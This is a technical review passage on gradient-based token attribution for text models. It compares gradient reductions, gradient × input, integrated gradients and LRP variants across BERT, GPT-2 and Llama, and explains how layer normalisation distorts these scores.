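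On all four LSTMs trained for the comparison, the dot product ranked more of these words at the top than any other reduction did. On one, it recovered 50.2% of the words, compared with 38.2% for the L2 norm and 33.5% for the sum. The sum and the dot product often gave the same word opposite signs. In one non-septic document, the dot product gave "negative" and "infection" positive scores, as the labelling rule would suggest, while the signs from the sum made little sense.

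*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared a wider range of attribution methods on three datasets (sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets) and three architectures (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT). One test measured plausibility by comparing the scores with words that human annotators had marked. Another measured faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of tokens, and calculating the area under the resulting performance curve. Gradient-based methods did best overall.

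Later papers by Pezeshkpour and colleagues and by Modarressi and colleagues cite this study for different reductions, the first for taking the mean of the gradient and the second for multiplying the gradient by the input. The study's finding favours gradient methods in general and doesn't establish which of these reductions is better.

The masking test also misses some errors that matter in the planted-token test. The film reviews had 835 tokens on average, so the first step masked about 83 of them at once. A method would score no worse for ranking the decisive token 80th instead of first.

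### Decoder models

GPT-2 and Llama are decoder models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared gradient reductions on four such models and two BERT models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They used subject–verb agreement, as in "The officers that love the skater smile", where the plural verb "smile" depends on "officers". They took the gradient of the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, then checked whether the two highest-scoring tokens included part of the subject. They used only the sentences where the model chose the correct verb form, from a dataset of about 29,000.

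| Model | Gradient norm | Dot product | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

The norm did much better than the dot product on BERT and GPT-2, but slightly worse on Llama, where neither was far above random. Arras and colleagues tried both the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported only the better one, which gives the norm a small advantage.

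AttnLRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer under modified rules, reached 0.88 on both Llama models. The weak scores from other methods on Llama therefore don't mean that the models ignored the subject. The researchers could not explain why the results differed so much between model families.

Yin and Neubig (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in an earlier study, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They tested the L1 norm and the dot product on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the same size as GPT-2 XL, and on the similar GPT-Neo. On average, the dot product ranked the grammatically relevant word higher than the L1 norm did.

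Both studies used grammar to define the correct answer and compared the model's preference for one output over another. But Yin and Neubig used short constructed sentences covering 12 grammatical patterns, including pronouns and determiners, while Arras and colleagues used natural sentences and only subject–verb agreement. The choice of sentences could have changed the ranking, though neither study tested this directly.

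In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found almost no difference between gradient methods on the larger models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their test treats each token's score as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it instead removes each embedding with that probability.

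An earlier version of this test favoured methods with high average scores, because it kept more of the text for them. With random scores, it kept 80 tokens of a film review on average, compared with 21 for the plain gradient, and random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.087). Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power that made the expected share of kept tokens equal across methods.

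After this correction, the averages for "Saliency" (the plain gradient) and "Input×Gradient" differed by at most 0.004 on either measure. For one of the two models, both methods did slightly worse on comprehensiveness than random scores did.

This result doesn't necessarily show that the L2 norm and the dot product perform equally well. Huang and Chan computed the scores with the default settings of the Inseq library, and the test requires values between 0 and 1. Their "Input×Gradient" scores may therefore have been elementwise norms or some other unsigned version rather than signed dot products.

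### Why studies rank the reductions differently

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies handle negative scores. Bastings and colleagues rank tokens by their support for the prediction, so a token with a large negative score falls to the bottom. Sushil and colleagues rank by absolute value, which would put the same token at the top. This choice can change the result for a dot product or a mean, but not for a norm, which is never negative.

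Arras and colleagues included a measure that shows the opposite problem. It counts a subject token as correct only if its score is positive, and any other token only if its score is zero or negative. The gradient norm scored 0.041 on BERT base because it gives almost every token a positive score. Random scores reached 0.500 and the dot product 0.497, even though the norm was far better at finding the subject.

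Studies also define importance differently. The L2 norm suits the planted-token test because swapping a planted token can reverse the label, so the output should be highly sensitive to that token. A test that sets embeddings to zero comes closer to measuring what the dot product estimates. Human annotations may match neither quantity, because annotators mark words that seem relevant to them.

Removal tests also introduce error because first-order estimates ignore curvature. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows that this error grows with the square of the size of the change, and deleting or masking a token is a large change. A low score in a removal test may therefore reflect curvature rather than a poor choice of reduction.

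The procedure was the same for BERT and the LSTM in the planted-token test, and for GPT-2 and Llama in the agreement test, so these differences in method don't explain why the results differed within each pair. The best reduction therefore depends partly on the model. The evidence for the L2 norm is strong for BERT classifiers with simple shortcuts, but it doesn't carry over to Llama. A developer using another model could plant a shortcut in its training data and see which reduction finds it, but this requires training a separate copy.

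## Embedding length and layer normalisation

BERT applies layer normalisation to each token's input vector before the first attention layer. This removes nearly all information about the vector's length and distorts two common attribution scores. The gradient norm becomes larger for shorter vectors, and gradient × input shrinks almost to zero.

### Two consequences of removing length

Layer normalisation takes a vector x, subtracts the mean μ of its components and divides by their spread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

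LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where σ² is the variance of the components and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The model learns γ and β in training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen use, divides by the root mean square of the components without subtracting the mean.

Ignoring ε, multiplying x by a positive number c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so the result stays the same. If the rest of the model receives x only in this normalised form, its output f satisfies

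f(cx) = f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives c∇f(cx) = ∇f(x), so

∇f(cx) = ∇f(x) / c

The gradient therefore scales as 1 over the vector's length. If two tokens have vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths 1.0 and 1.5, they produce exactly the same output at the same place in a text, but the gradient norm for the shorter vector is 1.5 times as large.

Differentiating f(cx) = f(x) with respect to c instead, at c = 1, gives

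∇f(x) · x = 0

This is gradient × input, so the score is zero for every token, whatever the token does to the output.

Both effects appear in a model that divides a two-component vector by its length and outputs the first component of the result.

| Quantity | Length 1.0 | Length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.43, −0.32) |
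| Gradient norm | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |

Without normalisation, the gradient would be (1, 0). Normalisation removes its component along the input vector, which turns the gradient by 37 degrees in this two-dimensional example. In a real model the turn is usually much smaller. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) looked for directions inside language models that correspond to particular predictions. They calculated these directions with and without the derivative of layer normalisation, and the cosine similarity between the two was never below 0.998. They also proved that for a random direction in d dimensions the expected angle is less than 2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1)), which is about 4 degrees for BERT's 768 dimensions.

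A turn this small can still remove all of gradient × input. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along x. Removing that part shortens the gradient by less than 0.1%, so the L2 norm hardly changes apart from the 1/length factor. But the dot product with x measures only the part that normalisation removes. This is probably one reason the L2 norm was much more reliable than the dot product at finding planted tokens in BERT.

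### How much of gradient × input remains

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated what remains once ε is part of the formula. They write R(xᵢ) for the relevance of a component, meaning the component times its derivative. For the core of layer normalisation, without γ and β, their Proposition 3.2 states

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

where x is the vector before normalisation and y the vector after it. The factor in brackets equals ε / (ε + Var[x]).

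The proof has two steps. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so it preserves the total. For the division, let x̃ be the centred vector and V its variance. Stretching x̃ by c gives the normalised vector cx̃ / √(c²V + ε), and its derivative with respect to c at c = 1 is

x̃ε / (V + ε)^(3/2) = y · ε / (V + ε)

A small stretch therefore changes each component of y by ε / (V + ε) times as much as it would without the division.

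BERT's standard configuration sets ε to 10⁻¹². An input vector of length 1.4 with 768 components that average about zero has a variance of 1.4²/768, or about 0.0026. The remaining fraction is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so a computed score of this size would be mostly rounding error.

Ali and colleagues describe the mean and variance as computed over the tokens of a text, and possibly over a batch of texts. BERT computes them over the components of each token's vector. The algebra is the same, but in BERT the collapse affects each token's score separately when normalisation acts directly on that token's input vector.

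### Integrated gradients from a zero vector

Integrated gradients might seem to avoid the problem, because it follows the output all the way from a baseline. With a zero baseline, however, the path only shrinks the input vectors. If all the vectors that enter the normalisation shrink together, the point at α on the path is αx, and the gradient at token i is

∇ᵢf(αx) = ∇ᵢf(x) / α

Software evaluates this gradient at m points α₁ to αₘ and takes the average, so the score is approximately

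scoreᵢ ≈ (xᵢ · ∇ᵢf(x)) × (1/m) Σₖ 1/αₖ

The second factor is the same for every token, so the method ranks the tokens exactly as gradient × input does. For 100 points at 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, this factor is about 5.2.

The exact integral can give a different ranking, because ε matters very close to zero. At α, the normalised vector has reached this fraction of its final length:

α / √(α² + ε/Var[x])

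The normalised vector reaches 71% of its final length at α = √(ε/Var[x]), which is about 0.00002 with BERT's ε and the variance of 0.0026. A first step of 1/100 is 500 times as far from zero, and by then the vector is within about two millionths of its final length. The sampled points therefore miss almost the entire change in the output. Even with 1,000 points, the first step is 50 times as far from zero as 0.00002. Placing ten evenly spaced points before 0.00002 would take about 500,000 in total. The completeness check should reveal the error.

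This fits the planted-token results of Bastings and colleagues. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine of their BERT tests, and 1,000 points did little better than 100. The two methods gave different results on the LSTM, which multiplies each embedding directly by a weight matrix.

The explanation is an inference, and it depends on what the researchers set to zero. If only the word vectors shrank while the position vectors stayed fixed, the path would also change the direction of the input. If they scored the complete input vectors, the explanation would require the rounding errors to be similar at different points on the path, because these errors would be larger than the exact scores. The proportionality doesn't hold for a non-zero baseline such as the mask token, because that also changes the direction.

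### Word, position and type vectors in BERT

BERT normalises the sum of three vectors: the word vector w, the position vector p and the type vector t, which marks whether a token belongs to the first or second segment of the input. The gradient g is the same for all three, because each enters the sum directly. If gradient × input is zero for the sum, then

g · w = −g · (p + t)

The word vector alone can have a large score, but that score always equals the negative of the combined score of the position and type vectors.

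In the two-component example, suppose the input (0.6, 0.8) is the sum of a word vector (0.2, 0.9) and a remainder (0.4, −0.1). The gradient is (0.64, −0.48), so the word's score is −0.304 and the remainder's is +0.304. The word's score is negative even though its vector adds 0.2 to the component that the model outputs, because stretching the vector would mainly increase the second component of the sum and make the first smaller after normalisation.

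A highlighting tool that scores word vectors in BERT can therefore colour a word as evidence against a label just because of the position vector added to it. A tool that scores the complete sum avoids this problem, but its scores are close to zero. When two developers both report "gradient × input" for BERT, one may have scored the word vectors and the other the sum.

### Decoders with a residual path

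GPT-2 and Llama place normalisation inside each block, in front of the attention and feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues call this arrangement "Pre-LayerNorm" and BERT's, where normalisation comes after these layers, "Post-LayerNorm". In a pre-norm model, each layer S adds its result to an unnormalised copy of its input:

x_new = x + S(LN(x))

The first term is the residual path. With RMSNorm, each S gives the same result whatever the length of x, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls "layernorm blindness". The sum x_new can still change with the length of x, because a longer x makes up a larger share of it.

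In a decoder with only one block, the result for BERT would also hold for every token except the last. An earlier token can affect the next-word prediction only through the attention layer, which receives the token's vector after normalisation. The token's gradient × input is therefore zero up to ε, and its gradient scales inversely with the vector's length.

With two or more blocks, this result holds only partly. The first block adds a vector s to the token's vector x, so the second block receives LN(x + s). Stretching x leaves s unchanged but turns the sum towards x, which can change the output. Gradient × input then measures the effect of giving the original embedding more weight relative to what the first block added. If s is short compared with x, the direction of the sum hardly changes, and this contribution to the score is small.

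The value of ε also matters more in these models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives about 10⁻⁵ as typical, ten million times BERT's value. For an embedding whose components have a spread of 0.02, the remaining fraction is about 2.4%. A zero-baseline path reaches 71% of the final length later, at α = 0.16, so a path with 100 points would include about 16 before that point. There is therefore less reason to expect integrated gradients and gradient × input to agree in a decoder than in BERT.

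Not all newer models follow the pre-norm design. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, the original OLMo models used it exclusively, while OLMo 2 replaced it entirely and Gemma 2 includes normalisation after the layers. The change in OLMo 2 implies that the first attention layer receives an unnormalised embedding, in which case the embedding's length can affect the output directly.

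The position of the normalisation doesn't explain every difference between models. GPT-2 and Llama are both pre-norm, but the gradient norm and gradient × input ranked in opposite orders for the two models in the subject–verb agreement test.

### Embedding length and token frequency

The 1/length factor would do little harm if all embeddings had about the same length, but in BERT the length depends on how common a word is. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li et al., 2020) ranked words by frequency in Wikipedia and calculated the average L2 length of their BERT embeddings.

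| Frequency rank | Average length |
|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 |
| 100–500 | 1.04 |
| 500–5,000 | 1.22 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 1.45 |

The embeddings in the last group are about 1.5 times as long as those in the first. Other things being equal, the gradient norm is therefore larger for common words such as "the" than for rarer words.

The effect in BERT should be smaller than a factor of 1.5, because BERT normalises the sum of the word, position and type vectors. Suppose the position and type vectors add up to a vector of length 1 at right angles to the word vector. Word vectors of length 1.0 and 1.5 then give sums of length 1.41 and 1.80, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.27. Real tokens also differ in direction, which may affect the gradient more than length does.

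Very rare tokens can have short embeddings in other models. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they used an unusually short input embedding as a sign of under-training. In these models, a token that never appears in the training text receives no gradient updates to its input embedding, so weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters, can pull the embedding towards zero. BERT uses the same embeddings at its input and output, so even a token absent from the text receives updates as a wrong candidate for masked words.

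A short embedding can greatly increase the gradient norm. If an under-trained token's vector is a tenth as long as another in the same direction, its gradient norm is up to ten times as large in a one-block pre-norm model. This factor stops growing for extremely short vectors because the denominator √(σ² + ε) can't fall below √ε. Gradient × input also stops collapsing for these vectors, and about 91% of it remains when ε is 10⁻⁵ and σ is 0.001.

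The pieces of a split word can therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. A tokenizer may split a rare word into one common piece and one rare piece. If their BERT embeddings have lengths 1.0 and 1.45, the length factor alone raises the common piece's gradient norm by up to 45% relative to the rare one's. In a decoder where the rare piece is under-trained, the length factor could instead raise the rare piece's gradient norm. Li and colleagues grouped words by frequency, so their measurements don't show whether pieces marked "##" follow the same trend.

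Multiplying the gradient norm by the length of the vector that the model normalises would cancel the factor c, because c‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖/c = ‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖. In BERT, that vector is the summed embedding. The product measures sensitivity to a change of a given percentage instead of a given size. It still has no sign and doesn't satisfy completeness, and it may not make the rankings more faithful.

### Treating the normalising factor as a constant

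Ali and colleagues repair gradient × input by changing the derivative of layer normalisation. They compute the denominator as usual but treat it as a constant in the backward pass:

y = (x − E[x]) / [√(ε + Var[x])]_constant

The model's output stays the same, and the modified operation is linear in x, so it preserves total relevance. In PyTorch, the change takes one call to `detach()` in each normalisation layer. The developer then computes gradient × input as before.

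In the two-component example, the repaired gradient is (1, 0) for the vector of length 1.0 and (0.67, 0) for the vector of length 1.5. Gradient × input is now 0.6 for both, which equals the output. The gradient norm still falls from 1 to 0.67, so the repair removes the length bias only from gradient × input.

The repaired score gives the vector's share of the output with the normalising factor held at its current value. Unlike the original score, it does not estimate what happens when the vector shrinks, because in the real model the factor would also change and cancel most of the effect.

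Ali and colleagues use the repair as part of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network, giving each input of a layer a share in proportion to its contribution. They also treat the attention weights as constants, which removes a second break in completeness.

They tested the two changes separately on sentiment classifiers and other models. The classifier for SST-2 film-review sentences used BERT's tokenizer and embeddings and reached 81.3% accuracy. The activation test starts with a text of only "unknown" tokens and restores the original tokens from highest score to lowest. The result is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The pruning test replaces tokens with "unknown" from the smallest absolute score upwards and measures the squared change in the logits.

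| Method on SST-2 | Activation area (higher is better) | Pruning error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 3.97 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 2.56 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 |
| Attention with gradients (GAE) | 0.821 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| With constant normalising factor | 0.907 | 1.78 |
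| With both | 0.908 | 1.56 |

The normalisation repair alone raises the activation area from 0.847 to 0.907, and adding the attention repair raises it by only another 0.001. In the pruning test, the attention repair contributes more. The normalisation repair improves both measures on all nine datasets, seven of which are text. On the text datasets, the gain in activation area ranges from 0.015 for full film reviews to 0.083 for emotions in tweets.

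Unrepaired gradient × input still beat the attention scores on SST-2. It also had a larger activation area than last-layer attention and attention rollout on the other six text datasets, although rollout did slightly better in the pruning test on three of them. In most of these tests, a developer would therefore gain nothing by using raw attention weights instead of unrepaired gradients.

One possible explanation for how this result fits with the collapse to zero is that the total can collapse without each token's score being zero. If the scores refer to vectors after BERT's first normalisation, the next normalisation acts on vectors in which attention has already mixed the tokens. Positive and negative scores can then cancel in the total while individual scores remain large enough to rank the tokens. Ali and colleagues describe their inputs as embeddings with position information in the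 first layer, which doesn't specify whether they come before or after the first normalisation.

The researchers also compared the sum of the scores with the model's output. The sum of the repaired scores was much closer to the output on both models they checked. Small differences remained, probably because the bias terms in linear layers also account for part of the output. On a model for handwritten digits, the sum of the unrepaired gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

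One example is a film review that mentions "eastwood". The repaired method gave the name little relevance and highlighted words such as "best" and "virtues". Those highlights are more plausible to a reader, but only the replacement tests give evidence of faithfulness.

### LibraGrad

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, arrived at the same repair from a broader version of completeness. They count the bias terms inside the network as inputs too, and require

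f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + Σᵢ ∇_bᵢ f · bᵢ

Networks made of linear layers and piecewise-linear activation functions satisfy this equation almost everywhere. The equation fails when two parts of a network are multiplied, because the product rule adds f(x) once for each part, giving a total of 2f(x). Dividing one part by another gives a total of zero, because the denominator's contribution cancels the numerator's. Layer normalisation needs a separate proof because its denominator does not itself satisfy the equation. Mehri and colleagues show that the total for layer normalisation approaches zero as ε does, which agrees with Proposition 3.2.

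LibraGrad treats the normalising denominator, the attention weights and the gates in smooth activation functions such as GELU as constants. It also halves the gradient of each branch where a model multiplies two learned branches, as in the SwiGLU layers of many language models. With all these changes, a transformer satisfies the equation, and the computation still takes one backward pass.

The LibraGrad experiments cover only vision models. One test hides image patches from highest to lowest score and measures how quickly the model's accuracy falls; higher results are better. Averaged over four image datasets, LibraGrad raised gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on a set of medical X-rays the result fell from 25.5 to 21.6. It raised FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input over all layers and bias terms, from 48.1 to 62.8.

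The LRP rules of Ali and colleagues scored 33.9 in the same comparison, below unrepaired gradient × input, so restoring completeness doesn't guarantee a better ranking. We also can't assume that the large gain for FullGrad+ carries over to token attribution without a test on text, especially since most of the methods with large gains combine information from several layers.

### LRP for language models since 2024

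Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) later extended LRP to larger language models in *AttnLRP*, testing it on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention weights, whereas Ali and colleagues treat those weights as constants. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the same difference for vision transformers.

The two methods are much closer in how they handle normalisation. Arras and colleagues prove that holding the standard deviation constant and then computing gradient × input implements the LRP rule for layer normalisation. They use the same approach for RMSNorm and for AttnLRP. With RMSNorm's denominator held constant, each output component depends on only one input component, so its relevance passes back unchanged. Their implementation of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

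The table sets their LRP results from the subject–verb agreement test beside those for gradient × input.

| Model | Gradient × input | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.292 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | 0.212 | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.321 | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.377 | 0.747 | 0.885 |

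Both LRP methods did far better than gradient × input on every model. They also treat attention and activation functions differently, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from normalisation. The plain gradient norm matched AttnLRP on BERT base but was barely better than random scores on Llama.

Whether LRP or AttnLRP works better depends on the test as well as the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares both methods' scores with the effect of removing each token in turn. On BERT, LRP with constant attention weights correlated better with these effects for two film-review datasets, although AttnLRP had done better on the same model in the agreement test. Treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers. The paper also proves that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different scores for two networks that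 compute the same function.

Completeness hasn't been the deciding factor for everyone who uses these methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces language models' errors back to input tokens, starting from the difference between the logits of the wrong token and an alternative. It uses AttnLRP for its faithfulness, even though the method relaxes strict completeness. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses rules from AttnLRP to score tokens in models that process both images and text. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses completeness to design rules for Mamba, a type of sequence model that handles long texts efficiently.

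RelP, the patching method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, also uses the constant-factor rule. Normalisation is probably a smaller problem for patching than for gradient × input. If g · a = 0 for the current vector a, the estimated effect of replacing a with b is g · (b − a) = g · b, which need not be zero. This could help explain why Baroni and colleagues found no improvement in attribution patching after they removed layer normalisation from GPT-2. The collapse only affects scores that compare a vector with a shorter version of itself, and gradient × input is the extreme case because it compares the vector with zero.

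## Baselines and paths between embeddings in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline and the path from it to the text. A zero baseline can fail in BERT because layer normalisation cancels most of the effect of shrinking a vector, so researchers have tried other baselines. They have also tried bending the path, because the points on a straight line between two embeddings don't correspond to tokens. In tests on sentiment classifiers, changing the baseline has usually helped more than bending the path.

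### What each baseline stands for

Changing the baseline can change the sign of a token's score. In a linear model with gradient g, a token with embedding x has a score of g · (x − b), where b is the baseline. The sentiment classifier has g = (1, −2), and the embedding of "good" is (2, 0.5). With a zero baseline, "good" scores 1. If the baseline is a mask token with the embedding (1, −1), "good" scores −2. It then counts against a positive review because the classifier would rate the mask token more positively.

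| Baseline | What it stands for | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | An input with no length or direction | Usually none |
| Padding token | Filler that evens out text lengths | Filler that models normally ignore |
| Mask token | A hidden word | BERT learns to guess the word behind it |
| Unknown token | A word the tokenizer can't represent | Rare |
| Average embedding | The centre of the vocabulary | None |

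Researchers disagree about whether training changes the padding token's embedding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to that of a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suggest that training may have changed it. Both papers recommend the mask token instead, which BERT has learned to treat as a stand-in for any word. But BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text, while the baseline hides all of them.

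Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, come closer to having a trained baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for such a model and describes every point on the path as a state from training. That seems too strong, because training replaces tokens with masks outright, so only the two ends of the path clearly occur in training. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends integrated gradients to these models and shows that completeness still holds.

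Decoder models have no token trained to represent missing information, and papers use different baselines. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses zero vectors for two Phi-3 models. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space, which, unlike a zero vector, corresponds to a real token. For a related method called layer conductance, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaces every token with the one whose vocabulary ID is 0, so the baseline depends on how the vocabulary happens to be ordered.

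*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that replacing tokens with zero vectors during further training often produced infinite gradients, while replacing them with the average embedding did not. This was a training experiment, so it doesn't show which baseline gives better attribution scores.

Many researchers look for a baseline with an output close to zero, because the scores then add up to the model's output. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output for baselines of different lengths. With 25 to 100 tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for mask tokens and between 0.69 and 1.12 for padding tokens. With a single token, it was about 1.4 for both, so the mask token was no better on very short texts.

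An output of zero isn't always neutral, however. If the output is the probability of one of two classes, the neutral value is 0.5. With a baseline that gives 0.5, the scores for a text with a probability of 0.9 add up to 0.4, which is how much the text raises the probability above an even guess.

### Points between tokens

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 token embeddings in a 768-dimensional space, and a straight line between two of them will almost never pass through a third. Integrated gradients also moves all the token embeddings at once, so halfway along the path, every position holds a blend of its token's embedding and the baseline embedding.

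Training adjusts the model's outputs only for real tokens and leaves its behaviour at points between their embeddings largely unconstrained. Completeness doesn't solve this problem, because how the scores are divided among the tokens still depends on the gradients at those points.

Two small models show the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the actual token is present and 0 at the baseline, and compare f = x₁x₂ with h = x₁²x₂. Both models output 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, so no test on text could tell them apart. On the straight path x₁ = x₂ = α, the scores are:

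| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁x₂ | ∫ α dα = ½ | ∫ α dα = ½ |
| h = x₁²x₂ | ∫ 2α² dα = ⅔ | ∫ α² dα = ⅓ |

Integrated gradients gives equal scores for models that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. This property doesn't apply to f and h because they differ at points between the token embeddings.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) plots a large language model's gradients at several points on the path from zero vectors to the full text. In one example, the word "Columbia" should have decided whether the model predicted "liberal" or "conservative". Near zero, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, early tokens that attract attention whatever their content. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The early part of the path dominated the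 total and obscured the contribution of "Columbia".

### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes closer to real words. The method builds the path backwards, from the word to a padding baseline:

1. Anchor search: look through the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and choose one as the anchor.
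2. Monotonic adjustment: keep every component of the anchor that lies between the word's value and the baseline's value. Replace each of the others with w − (w − b)/m, where w and b are the word's and the baseline's values for that component and m is the number of points.
3. Repeat: use the adjusted vector as a point on the path and search again from the anchor.
4. Sum: at each point, multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, then add up the products.

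For example, suppose the word "good" is at (2, 0.5), the baseline is at (0, 0), the anchor "fine" is at (1.5, 0.8), and m = 10. The anchor's first component, 1.5, lies between 0 and 2, so the method keeps it. The second, 0.8, isn't between 0 and 0.5, so the method replaces it with 0.5 − 0.5/10 = 0.45. The new point is (1.5, 0.45), and the step from there to "good" is (0.5, 0.05). If the gradient at the new point is (1, −2), this step adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the score.

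The new point is no longer the embedding of "fine" or of any other token, so the method still computes gradients at points outside the vocabulary. Sanyal and Ren offer two ways to limit the adjustment. Greedy chooses the neighbour that would move least, and MaxCount chooses the one with the most components already in range.

They measure the remaining distance with the word-approximation error, which is the average distance from each point on the path to the nearest token embedding:

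WAE = (1/m) Σₖ minᵥ dist(wₖ, v)

Here wₖ is point k on the path and v runs over the vocabulary. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the film-review sentences of SST-2, the error fell from 0.344 on the straight path to 0.227 with MaxCount. The MaxCount points were still about two-thirds as far from real tokens as those on the straight path.

The error also depends on how far the word is from the baseline. On a straight path with evenly spaced points, the distance to the nearer end averages a quarter of the path's length, so the error can't be much larger than that. RoBERTa's error of 0.669 may therefore be higher only because its embeddings lie further apart.

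Sanyal and Ren compared the paths on three models and three review datasets. The main measure, log-odds, is the average change in the log probability of the predicted class after padding replaces the top-scored 20% of tokens. Lower values are better.

| Dataset and model | Straight path | Greedy | MaxCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 |
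| SST-2, BERT | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.446 | −0.878 | −0.795 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.470 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.641 | −1.152 | −0.995 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.501 | −0.467 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.368 | −0.393 | −0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.789 | −1.056 | −0.874 |

A value of −0.950 means that the probability typically falls to 39% of its original value, and −1.259 means that it falls to 28%. The paper reports that the new method wins in eight of the nine settings, counting the better of the two variants each time. The exception is RoBERTa on full IMDB reviews. In a separate test on 100 sentences, human judges also preferred the new method's highlights, which is evidence that the highlights are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

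It is less clear that the gains come from staying close to real words. The correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds averaged 0.32 across the nine settings, ranging from −0.68 to 1.00, and each correlation was calculated from only three values, one per path. On DistilBERT, anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary still achieved about 90% of the improvement on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes.

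### Completeness with a limited number of points

In theory, completeness holds for any continuous path from the baseline to the text. In practice, adding more points to a bent path doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Sanyal and Ren report the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output for DistilBERT on SST-2:

| Points on the path | Straight path | Discretized path |
|---|---|---|
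| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Adding points to a straight path divides the same line more finely, but adding points to the discretized path makes it longer because each one adds a detour. Sanyal and Ren instead reduce the error by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds lowered the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

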